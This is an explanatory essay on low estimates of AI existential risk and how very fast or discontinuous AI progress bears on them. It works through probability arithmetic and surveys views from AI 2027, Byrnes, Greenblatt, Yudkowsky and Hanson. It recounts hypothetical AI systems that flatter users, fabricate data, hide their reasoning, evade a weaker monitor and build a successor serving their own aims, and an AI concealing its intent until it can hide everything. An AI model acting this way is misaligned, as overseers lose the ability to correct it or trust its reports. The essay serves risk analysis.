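# Low estimates of AI risk and the possibility of very fast or sudden AI progress

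## What low estimates assume, and how to test them

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have estimated "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. They usually mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A low estimate is a stated probability of about 10% or less that AI will cause such a catastrophe by a given date. People within this range can hold very different views. Someone who estimates 10% believes AI poses a danger that few governments would accept from any other technology, while someone who estimates 0.1% may think the whole subject is overblown.

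In either case, the figure is a total over every course AI development might take, weighted by likelihood. It therefore includes a judgment about the courses in which AI improves extremely fast, whether or not the person who gave the figure considered them. Much of the reasoning behind low estimates concerns slower courses. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks debates on AI risk into chains of argument, reports that sceptics expect advanced AI to come from a gradual process under human guidance, and argue that without a fast takeoff society has time to observe, debate and respond. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

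### Why gradual progress supports a low estimate

The main technical worry is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody can yet prove that a powerful system is aligned, so developers work by trial and error. They train a model, test it, release it, watch what goes wrong and change the next one. This is tolerable as long as the errors are survivable. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, a flaw will usually show up first in a system too weak to do great damage, and a fix that worked there has a fair chance of working on the next one.

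OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a company policy based on gradual progress. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive at a single moment. If AGI arrives that way, developers can only practise for it beforehand. OpenAI did so by holding back its early language model GPT-2, though the model's modest abilities hardly called for such caution. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it releases each one to learn how to make the next one safe.

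Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the same expectation among the five core assumptions of Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It means they need to prepare only for what could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily capable AI. If they can see that models will soon be good at hacking, they can improve the detection of misuse before then. They also count on customers to discover abilities that the company's own testers missed.

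Gradual progress also helps governments, because they mostly legislate in response to events. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is two outsiders' reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning, which they don't fully accept. It argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because lawmakers, safety researchers and the public can then adapt to very powerful systems that already exist. The essay adds that developers will probably use each generation of AI to help align the next, which works better when the two are close in ability.

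Matthew Barnett combined these pieces into a low estimate in his reply to Colbourn (2023), *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, which asked people with low estimates what they expected to go right. The first step in his ten-step scenario was that general AI ability would make no further sudden leap much greater than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. As a result, researchers would know roughly what the next systems could do. Politicians would pass wide-reaching laws before AI could threaten a takeover, and companies would spend billions on safety to get through government audits. David Johnston, who was much less confident of a good outcome, argued in the same thread that people need no special foresight. He argued that they will invest in control about as much as recent experience seems to warrant, and that this will be enough if no sudden change breaks the methods that worked before. Of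 the three steps in his argument, he was least confident that no such change would occur.

The argument is that gradual progress gives people many chances to correct a mistake, which is much better than having one. They may not use those chances, since developers can ignore a small early failure and legislators can fail to act for a decade.

### Compressed progress and jumps

Barnett added that his first step did not mean slow progress. The fast branch covers futures in which years of AI progress happen within months or less. The gradual branch covers all other futures, those with time to test, fail, repair and regulate between one level of ability and the next. Progress in the fast branch can be either compressed progress or a jump.

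Compressed progress is very fast in calendar time but still in step with the research labour and computing power that go into it. If a company set a hundred thousand AI systems to do the work of research engineers, five years' worth of improvements might take five months. Each improvement would still build on the one before, and a plot of the models' ability against total effort would show a smooth curve. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes similar compression on a larger scale, with a century of technological progress in a few years.

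A jump, which many writers call a discontinuity, is a large gain in general ability without a matching rise in labour or computing power. A training run with an ordinary budget produces a system far more capable than its predecessors, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from them.

Some older technologies developed gradually and others arrived abruptly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of firearms, which developed gradually from arquebus to musket to rifle, even when the industrial revolution quickened the pace. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a chain reaction needs several breakthroughs at once, and a project that lacks one of them has produced something mostly useless. Powered flight also arrived abruptly, in large part because so few people were working on it. That last explanation hardly fits AI, which receives enormous effort. Someone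 who expects a jump therefore has to believe that general intelligence is like nuclear weapons, in that some set of components does little until the last one is in place.

The difference matters for safety work mainly because it affects whether people can use one AI system to supervise another. If ability rises steeply but without a break, there is always a slightly weaker system that can help supervise the newest one. The essay argues that this method could survive even a very fast takeoff, but that a jump would probably defeat it because the supervising system would be too much weaker than the new one. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that there will be no large jumps relative to inputs, but they set no limit on the pace of progress in calendar time. They accept that a feedback loop in automated research could leave very little time to notice problems and react, and they plan to use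 AI to speed up safety research too. Faster research would not make legislatures and courts work faster, however. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the situation to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still dangerous.

Two triggers could start the fast branch. One is automated AI research, where AI systems produce better AI systems that are then better at the research. If this loop runs on improved algorithms and methods alone, without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Better software lets the same chips do more research. If *r* is above 1 and AI does all of the research, that extra labour more than offsets the growing difficulty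 of finding new ideas, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The other trigger is an algorithmic breakthrough, a new way of building or training AI that gets far more out of the same chips. Shah and colleagues consider it unlikely but possible that a radically different training technique could follow its own curve and start well above the current one. Automated research leads most directly to compressed progress, while a breakthrough leads most directly to a jump. The two triggers can combine, because automated researchers may find the breakthrough.

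### The sum behind a low estimate

Let *f*, the branch probability, be the probability that the fast branch happens, and let *R*, the branch risk, be the probability of existential catastrophe if it does. Every future belongs to one branch or the other, so the laws of probability give

total risk = *f* × *R* + (1 − *f*) × (risk in the gradual branch).

The equation holds whatever one believes about AI, so anyone with a view on three of its four quantities must accept what those views imply about the fourth. The equation doesn't identify causes or provide numbers.

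People tend to drop the last term, but they should keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly divides existential risk into outcomes that involve a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and outcomes that don't, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment. It allows analysts to leave out the second group only if they explicitly assume its probability is zero. Barnett himself has described a disaster without any sudden break, in which AI takes over nearly all work within about a decade, people hand over real power while keeping their titles, and the AI systems' values drift until the systems stop listening to people.

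Since the risk in the gradual branch cannot be negative, *f* × *R* can never exceed the total. Dividing by *f* gives a ceiling on the branch risk:

*R* ≤ total / *f*.

A hypothetical forecaster puts the total risk at 1% and the probability of the fast branch at 20%. Then *R* can be at most 5%, and only if she thinks the gradual branch is perfectly safe. If she gives the gradual branch a risk of 0.5%, that branch contributes 0.4 percentage points to her total, and *R* can be at most 3%. If *R* is actually 30%, the fast branch alone contributes 6 percentage points, so the total risk is at least six times her estimate. The table gives the maximum *R* for other combinations.

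| Stated total | *f* = 1% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 20% | *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | no limit | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | no limit | no limit | 50% | 20% |

The test constrains the lowest estimates most. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.1% and the chance of fast progress at 50% must believe that humanity would have at least a 99.8% chance of surviving fast progress. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and the chance of fast progress at 20% can consistently believe that fast progress would carry a 50% risk.

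The equation also shows how much the total risk should change when someone revises *f*, the probability of fast progress. If the risks in the fast and gradual cases stay fixed, each percentage point added to *f* raises the total by one hundredth of the difference between them. With *R* at 30% and the gradual risk at 0.5%, raising *f* from 20% to 30% lifts the total from 6.4% to 9.35%. If the two risks are equal, changing *f* has no effect on the total. In practice, the same evidence may change more than one term. For example, evidence that AI can do safety research might raise *f* and lower *R*.

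A low estimate can survive this test in only three ways. The first is that *f* is tiny. With *R* at 30%, a total of 1% requires *f* to be no more than about 3.3%. The second is that the fast branch is fairly likely but the risky part of it is tiny. If *f* is 20%, made up of 19 points of compressed progress with a 2% risk and one point of jumps with a 40% risk, the branch adds only 0.78 percentage points to the total. The third is that *R* is low across the whole branch, because alignment is easy enough that even a jump would leave people with systems that do as they intend. The "second" and "third" positions both produce a low average *R*, but defending the second requires showing that ability keeps step with inputs, while defending the third requires showing that AI systems stay aligned even when it does not.

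### Which numbers fit together

This works only if the estimates refer to the same thing, including the same outcome, and published estimates often don't. Barnett gave a low estimate for a sudden AI takeover that quickly kills everyone, and a higher one for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. His favourable scenario ends with AI systems running the world and humanity in comfortable retirement. Someone who considers a permanent loss of control a catastrophe might count that scenario as one.

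Deadlines have to match too. A forecaster may think a fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening if human-level AI ever arrives. If she also thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, her *f* for a total that runs to 2050 is at most 10%.

The word "fast" causes the most confusion because writers define it differently. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence and called it fast if it took minutes to days, and moderate if it took months to years. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a much earlier starting point, measuring from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to when it can automate 100%. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reserved "fast" for a breakthrough within a small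 group and used "slow" for a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the wider economy. A "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense can therefore still be compressed progress and belong to the fast branch. Rejecting a takeoff of minutes or days also does not rule out one of six months.

Multiplying a group's median estimates can also give a different risk from the one most of its members estimate. Suppose three forecasters give *f* and *R* as 50% and 1%, 1% and 50%, and 10% and 10%. The median of each quantity is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives a 1% risk from the fast branch, but two of the three forecasters put that risk at 0.5%.

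## The case that fast progress overturns low estimates

Most low estimates depend on four safeguards: small early failures, rounds of testing and repair, outside audits, and legislation. Critics argue that these safeguards take months or years to work, and that very fast progress would be over before then. If so, the risk in the fast branch, *R*, could be tens of per cent, and the total risk could be as low as 1% only if the probability of that branch, *f*, were very small.

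A catastrophe requires a system with a dangerous flaw, so the critics' case depends on more than speed. If developers reliably built trustworthy systems at the first attempt, they would have little to correct. The critics believe that present methods would leave dangerous flaws in very capable AI. Fast progress matters to them because it affects whether anyone finds those flaws while they can still be fixed.

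### Automated research in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of the automated-research route. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose models each take over more of the work of building the next. The scenario measures the acceleration by how many times faster the company improves its algorithms than it would with human researchers alone.

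In 2026 the company's model, Agent-1, helps human researchers, who still choose the experiments and interpret the results. The multiple is about 1.5, and all four safeguards work. OpenBrain sells the model, so customers find its faults, and the next version is similar enough that most repairs work on it too. People do start to understand the code less well. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how AI companies use their own systems, reports that already, often nobody, including the AI systems, understands well how a piece of AI-written code works or fits into the whole. It adds that much AI research can tolerate this.

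In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 makes algorithmic progress three times as fast in early 2027 as it would be without AI, and the researchers become managers of AI teams. The safety staff conclude that the model could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, though they cannot tell whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps it for internal research, so customers can no longer contribute, and outside auditors depend on the company for any access.

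Agent-3 follows in March, after two algorithmic breakthroughs. One of them lets the model reason in strings of numbers instead of written English, so people can no longer read its reasoning. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, and by June the multiple is about ten. Agent-3 sometimes flatters its users or makes up data to improve a result. Further training makes the lies rarer, but the staff cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. They keep testing and repairing it, but they now learn little when it passes a test. Most of them can no longer contribute to the research.

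In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, and the multiple reaches about fifty. People cannot supervise Agent-4 directly, so Agent-3 does, although it is less capable and can understand Agent-4's internal language no better than people can understand Agent-3's. OpenBrain gives Agent-4 the job of aligning its successor, Agent-5. People lose control at this point, because Agent-4 has acquired its own aims and sets out to build an Agent-5 that will serve those aims.

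One safeguard does work at this point. Agent-3 reports suspicious behaviour, and the safety team finds signs inside Agent-4 that it has reasoned about deception and takeover. A whistleblower goes to the press. A committee of executives and government officials then has to choose between slowing down and keeping a lead of a few months over a Chinese rival. In one ending, the committee carries on with quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity with biological weapons. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives.

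The disaster in *AI 2027* therefore happens despite a warning. People have evidence of the flaw and a few weeks to act on it, under heavy commercial and military pressure. No legislature could pass a law in that time, but an existing law that let officials halt the research could have made a difference.

*AI 2027* answers the complaint that nobody can say how rapid automated research would lead to a loss of control. But a scenario is weak evidence about probability, because a scenario writer chooses every step, and a chain of plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. A company could also refuse to take some of the steps, such as the switch to unreadable reasoning.

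The AI 2027 team has revised the scenario's dates more than once. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the model behind the scenario had, mostly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The later date lowers *f* for any near deadline. It would also give people longer to work with partly automated research before progress accelerates sharply, though they would still need to work out how to supervise something like Agent-4.

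*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of oversight, but not as a story. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. As people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to recognise them. Misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider all this uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

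### An audit at ten times the speed

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress could become if AI took over all of the research and nothing else held it back. Their central estimate is that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A three-month audit would then span about two and a half years' worth of progress, making its findings as outdated as those of a report published in October 2026 about a model from spring 2024.

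The table extends this arithmetic to the other multiples in *AI 2027* and to a law that takes two years to pass.

| Pace of progress | Time for one year's progress at today's pace | Progress during a three-month audit | Progress while a two-year law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| 3 times | 4 months | 9 months | 6 years |
| 10 times | about 5 weeks | 2.5 years | 20 years |
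| 50 times | about 1 week | 12.5 years | 100 years |

These figures assume a steady pace, which probably would not hold over two years. The pace could keep rising, or the possible improvements could run out long before a century's worth of them had happened. The multiples in *AI 2027* also apply only to algorithms, and overall progress would be somewhat slower than the table implies because it depends on chips as well. Even so, a threefold speed-up is enough to make an ordinary audit out of date by the time it is published.

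Faster progress also leaves time for fewer rounds of testing and repair. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and each two-month round has a 50% chance of removing the flaw if it is there. If it takes twenty months to get from the first signs of the flaw to a system that could do irreparable damage, developers can fit in ten rounds, and the chance that the flaw survives falls to about 0.04%. At ten times the pace, they have two months, enough for one round, and the chance is 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster progress could raise *R* from negligible to very large without making AI any harder to align.

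Someone with a low estimate could challenge two of the calculation's assumptions. The first is that the length of a round stays fixed. If AI made testing ten times faster as well, all ten rounds would fit back into the two months. Whether that would happen depends on the kind of danger. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where both are mostly digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it one person at a time.

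The calculation also treats the rounds as independent, which makes slow progress look safer than it is. A flaw that the tests cannot detect will survive ten rounds as easily as one. Agent-3's ambiguous improvement in honesty is an example. Extra time helps with such flaws only if people use some of it to invent better tests.

Safeguards prepared in advance can still work when progress is fast. An official with the legal power and technical means to stop a data centre can do so in an afternoon. Chan and colleagues argue for this kind of preparation because ordinary policymaking would fall behind. They want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, governments to develop ways to pause particular workloads, and both to have emergency plans ready. On the paper's own figures, the acceleration would take more than a year after full automation to reach the tenfold pace, which would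 give people warning if someone outside the companies could see it.

### A breakthrough with no dangerous predecessor

An algorithmic breakthrough could also eliminate the year of visible acceleration. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects superintelligence to come from a learning method that nobody has discovered yet. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He does not believe that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will ever reach that level, but he acknowledges that nearly everyone else in AI safety works on the assumption that they might.

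Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it rather little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with this one design, unmodified. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists and that language models don't have it. A machine that used such an algorithm could outdo the brain simply by being larger and faster, and by running as many copies that share what they learn.

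A new method could improve as gradually as the old one, but Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would improve suddenly because it would not learn mostly by imitation. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which gives them impressive abilities early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to reach human understanding by itself, much as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned without studying human games. For a long time it would be worse than language models at everything, and few people would pay attention to it. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would already have almost everything that superintelligence requires.

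Byrnes guesses that the remaining work would take between 0 and 30 person-years, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and possibly zero if a single training run passes both thresholds. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would provide enough computing power to train a human-level system, though he expects researchers to use ten or so data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. This route doesn't need AI to do AI research. Automated research could shorten the last part of an already short period, but he thinks the critical part would be over by then.

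The safeguards fail earlier in Byrnes's scenario than in *AI 2027*. While the method is still obscure, it produces only small demonstrations that are too weak to behave dangerously, so nobody can learn from dangerous behaviour. Legislators could act at this stage only by restricting papers about toy models, which Byrnes considers so unlikely that he calls the discussion a waste of time. Once the method works, he expects its developers to improve it instead of releasing it, so there would be no customers and perhaps little use even inside the organisation. Auditors could measure only what the system knew on the day of the test, because it would keep learning and might work out the next day what it had failed to understand. He estimates that after the discovery, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world would be able to train such a system, so inspectors watching the giant data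 centres would be looking in the wrong places.

Byrnes sees a little room for deliberate caution. A group that was far ahead and had kept its algorithm secret could use its lead to proceed in small steps, though he expects this to gain months at best. Otherwise, he thinks alignment methods and secure testing arrangements for brain-like AI have to be developed beforehand, while the AI still looks irrelevant. He regards a 50% chance of catastrophe as wildly over-optimistic, so his *R* is very high.

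Much of this rests on judgement. Byrnes makes his case for the low computing requirement in another essay, and says he won't argue in this one that language models must fall short. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large potential profit, and his counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and a recent redesign of the baseball bat. The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how long people would take to get from a poor version of that algorithm to a good one.

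### The 3% reply

A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives a probability of about 3% to a scenario of this kind. He links to Greenblatt (2025), *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, as his own essay, which identifies him as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His estimate covers only the case in which a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The team must do so before any larger and better-funded group has created powerful AI. He also assumes that other groups have not deliberately stopped advancing for a long period, for example because of government restrictions.

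Greenblatt's definition excludes much of what Byrnes considers possible. A takeoff that lasted six months, or one in a large company with thousands of chips, would count for Byrnes but not for Greenblatt. Greenblatt called the figure his rough personal view and said he would give a slightly higher one in a formal forecast, out of respect for people who disagree with him.

In the same comment, he gave higher probabilities for a broader event, a sudden advance worth at least two years of recent AI progress. He put this at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before extreme superintelligence. These figures are closer to what *f* measures, although they leave out compressed progress. For anyone whose total is 1%, raising *f* from 3% to 20% lowers the ceiling on the branch risk from 33% to 5%.

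Greenblatt expects something slower because an inferior version of a technology normally comes before a good one. Researchers would first get the new method to work inefficiently, on a huge cluster of chips, and would probably combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would have used far more computing power to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. He points out that the core of today's language models is also simple, and would fit in a guide of about thirty pages, yet researchers needed years to develop it into the present systems.

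He also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Computer programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play, if developers tuned the program properly at each level.

Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he cannot think of anything that would. Greenblatt suggests that efficiency could be the bottleneck. The new method might start out needing perhaps a thousand times as much computing power as the brain, and closing that gap would be slow. If he is right, the new method would still be a break with language models, but people would first encounter an inefficient and imperfect version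 of it.

### Getting it right the first time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied AI risk, make a more general argument. They divide AI development into the time before any AI could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can learn from their mistakes in the first period, but the methods they develop then must later work on an AI that could kill everyone. If those methods fail, nobody survives to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and they can't reach the probe to repair it after launch.

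Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems will come first and that people will study them, but they deny that success with those systems shows what will happen with a stronger one. Anyone defending a low estimate has to reply that people can learn enough about the stronger system from the weaker ones.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing. Paul Christiano had argued that people will probably have a slightly worse AI before they have an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would probably come first, but rejected the claim that it would already transform the world. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability or even 10% of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of what makes up a human brain but have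 made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

He thought the danger could change abruptly even where ability did not. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. The small early failure never occurs in this example, so the operators would see good behaviour and conclude that their methods worked, when the system was only waiting.

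Yudkowsky also used the first nuclear reactor as an example. An hour before physicists at the University of Chicago achieved a self-sustaining reaction in 1942, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one but produced hardly any power. This history supports him less than it seems to, because the physicists learned a lot from piles that had almost no effect on the world. Enrico Fermi's team had built a series of smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, and used measurements of them to estimate how large the final pile had to be. They also counted neutrons as the final pile grew, so they knew how close they were to a self-sustaining reaction.

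They were informative because neutrons behave the same way in a small pile as in a large one. The dispute about first tries is largely about whether AI systems are similarly consistent as they become more capable. If flaws appear in weak systems in roughly the form they will take in strong ones, developers can extrapolate, and the first dangerous system will hold few surprises. But if capable systems recognise tests and behave differently in them, the measurements become unreliable just when people need them.

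The first-try argument is much stronger against someone who expects jumps than against someone who expects only compressed progress. If there is a jump, people may learn little about the first dangerous system even from long study of the last safe one. If progress is only compressed, they mainly lack the time for that study.

Some people would rather avoid the critical try than prepare for it. Byrnes quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that people should try to ensure that no AI system is ever in a position to kill everyone and take over. Many AI systems of similar strength, under different owners, might keep one another in check, but Byrnes doubts that this would last. Each large advance exposes opportunities that weaker systems could not exploit, such as poorly secured chips or people who are easy to manipulate, and the first system able to exploit them could gain more power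 than all the others combined. He thinks that even if takeoff came in five steps instead of one, at least one step would be big enough for this to happen. That conclusion depends on takeoff being very short, as he expects. If it took several years, people and weaker AI systems would have time to remove many of these opportunities.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The scenarios leave room for someone to say that the fast branch is simply too unlikely to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a general reason for caution about very low figures. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has calculated the chance on the assumption that the argument behind the figure is sound. The argument may contain a mistaken theory, a poor model or an error in the arithmetic. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that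 the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". Neither term can be negative, so the true probability is at least P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*), however small the original figure was. The paper applied this to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole, and pointed out that physicists' arguments fail far more often than one time in a billion.

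Such failures happen in work by very capable people. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about six million tonnes of TNT. It exploded with the force of fifteen million, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert contributed to the reaction.

A hypothetical forecaster puts the risk from AI at 0.1% because she has an argument that progress will stay gradual and correctable. She is 90% confident in the argument and thinks the risk is 5% if it is wrong. Her overall estimate should therefore be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, almost six times her original figure. If she is 99% confident, it should be about 0.15%. To defend 0.1% as her overall estimate, she needs to be extremely sure of her argument or believe that the risk is tiny even if the argument fails.

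The obvious objection is that this reasoning can inflate any risk. No argument is completely certain, so a critic can always assign a small chance that it is mistaken and a small chance of disaster if it is. For a new household appliance, someone might assign a 0.1% chance that the engineers have misunderstood something basic about it and a 1% chance that the appliance would then destroy humanity, which gives a risk of one in 100,000. If companies launch ten thousand such products a year, the same reasoning implies a roughly 10% chance of extinction from appliances every year, which is absurd.

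The mistake in the appliance example is using 1% for P(*X* | not *A*). The formula requires this value but does not provide it, and an engineer's misunderstanding would almost never lead to the end of the world. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. For AI, the scenarios from Byrnes and from *AI 2027* are attempts to supply this value by describing what might happen if progress turned out not to be gradual. A reader who finds them fairly plausible has grounds for a conditional risk of several per cent or more, while one who finds them fanciful can use a much smaller number and keep the low estimate.

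A forecaster can also easily count fast progress twice with this formula. If *A* is the statement that progress stays gradual, then P(not *A*) is *f*, P(*X* | not *A*) is *R*, and the formula is the same sum of two branches already used to calculate the total. If her figure includes the fast branch, she should not add it again as model error. She should add only the chance of mistakes elsewhere, such as in her view of how well companies would behave in the gradual branch.

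The same correction applies to high estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 95%, but sees a 10% chance that their argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, should lower their estimate to 86%. That change is proportionally smaller than the forecaster's rise from 0.1% to 0.59%, so model error matters most for very low estimates. It matters much less for an estimate of 5% or 10%, which may already include a generous allowance for being wrong.

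## The answer that fast progress is very unlikely

Several prominent sceptics defend a low estimate by arguing that very fast progress is improbable, which keeps *f* small. They expect AI to keep improving, and some expect it to change the economy as much as electricity did, but they doubt that years of progress will happen in months. Few have put a number on that doubt, and they differ in what exactly they doubt.

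### No leap much larger than GPT-4

Matthew Barnett's ten-step scenario states the assumption most plainly. It begins with the assumption that no further leap will be much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the scenario, laws that let governments monitor computing power and software are then passed before AI can threaten a takeover.

The first step limits the size of each leap but not how often leaps come. It would allow a company to make a gain of the maximum size every month, which would leave a legislature that took a year to act twelve gains behind. Barnett therefore rules out jumps but not compressed progress. He even seems to think some compressed progress is plausible, since in his account of how things could go wrong, science speeds up at least tenfold as AI takes over the economy. Whether laws would come first in such a world also depends on how quickly legislators act,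 and we can't work that out from a forecast about the size of leaps.

Barnett gives a single-digit percentage for a sudden takeover that quickly kills everyone, but no separate figures for *f*, the chance of fast progress, or *R*, the risk if it happens. A total just under 10% fits an *f* of 20% with an *R* of almost 50%, so his estimate doesn't require a tiny *f*. He doesn't spell out what would follow from a large leap. Researchers would no longer know roughly what to expect, and his optimism would rest mostly on a later step in his argument, the claim that ordinary training tends to produce systems that are friendly to people.

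### Hanson and the rarity of big inventions

Robin Hanson, an economist who has disagreed with Yudkowsky about AI for many years, gives a much lower figure and a fuller argument for it. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) considers what he calls the "foom" scenario. In this scenario, an AI that is trying to improve itself finds a much faster way to do it than any earlier method. The method works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working until the AI's ability has grown by many orders of magnitude. The AI becomes an agent with its own goals, which change radically as it grows. Hanson puts the probability of all of this at "much less than one percent".

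He argues from experience with other technologies that three things are rare: very large single advances, which he calls lumpy; technologies that improve abilities across the board; and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties should be rarer still. He also doubts that capable AI systems naturally turn into agents, or that owners who heavily test and monitor a very profitable system would miss a radical change in its goals.

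*Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of an interview with him, gives some of the evidence about how lumpy progress is. Hanson points out that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not lumpy in any field, and that most innovation consists of many small advances. If many firms make these advances, a firm that finds one gains only a small lead. He allows that humans, farming and industry may each have arisen from a single underlying innovation. But he regards those as the three biggest innovations in history, and in each case large parts of the existing world grew together.

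The argument is weakest in how it combines the rare properties. If each of the three had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning method, would deny that they are independent. A better general learning method would be a large advance and a broad one for the same reason. Suppose a large advance has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, an 80% chance of being broad and a 30% chance of staying secret long enough. The chance of all three is then 2.4%, 24 times higher. Fast progress also makes secrecy easier, because a project that needs only a few weeks' lead doesn't have to keep its secret for long.

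*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as saying that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. At one doubling every three months, growth would be sixty times as fast as today's. Technological progress at close to that rate would count as compressed progress, so over a long enough period his *f* might be quite high. Hanson relies on the transition taking about a decade, which he considers plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems.

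He also relied on human-level AI being distant, and in the interview he put it at least a century away, perhaps several. According to AI Impacts' transcript, his first reaction to work on AI risk was that "probably now isn't the right time". AI has since advanced much faster than his timetable suggested, so anyone who uses his argument for a forecast to 2050 must now rely only on the size of innovations.

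Hanson's "much less than one percent" covers the whole chain, from the invention to the AI with altered goals, so it limits the product of *f* and *R* for this kind of jump. He doesn't estimate either separately. If such a jump had a 2% chance, its risk would have to be well under 50%, and if it had a 10% chance, well under 10%. He concedes drily that if he were wrong, the result would be "a suboptimal outcome" for humans. According to older second-hand accounts, he put the chance of a small group's runaway AI at about 1% and considered that enough to justify precautions. The same accounts put his estimate of existential risk from AI of every kind, including computer emulations of human brains, between 1% and 50%. If that range is accurate, Hanson's estimate is low for one scenario but not clearly low overall.

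### Thorstad and the missing growth assumption

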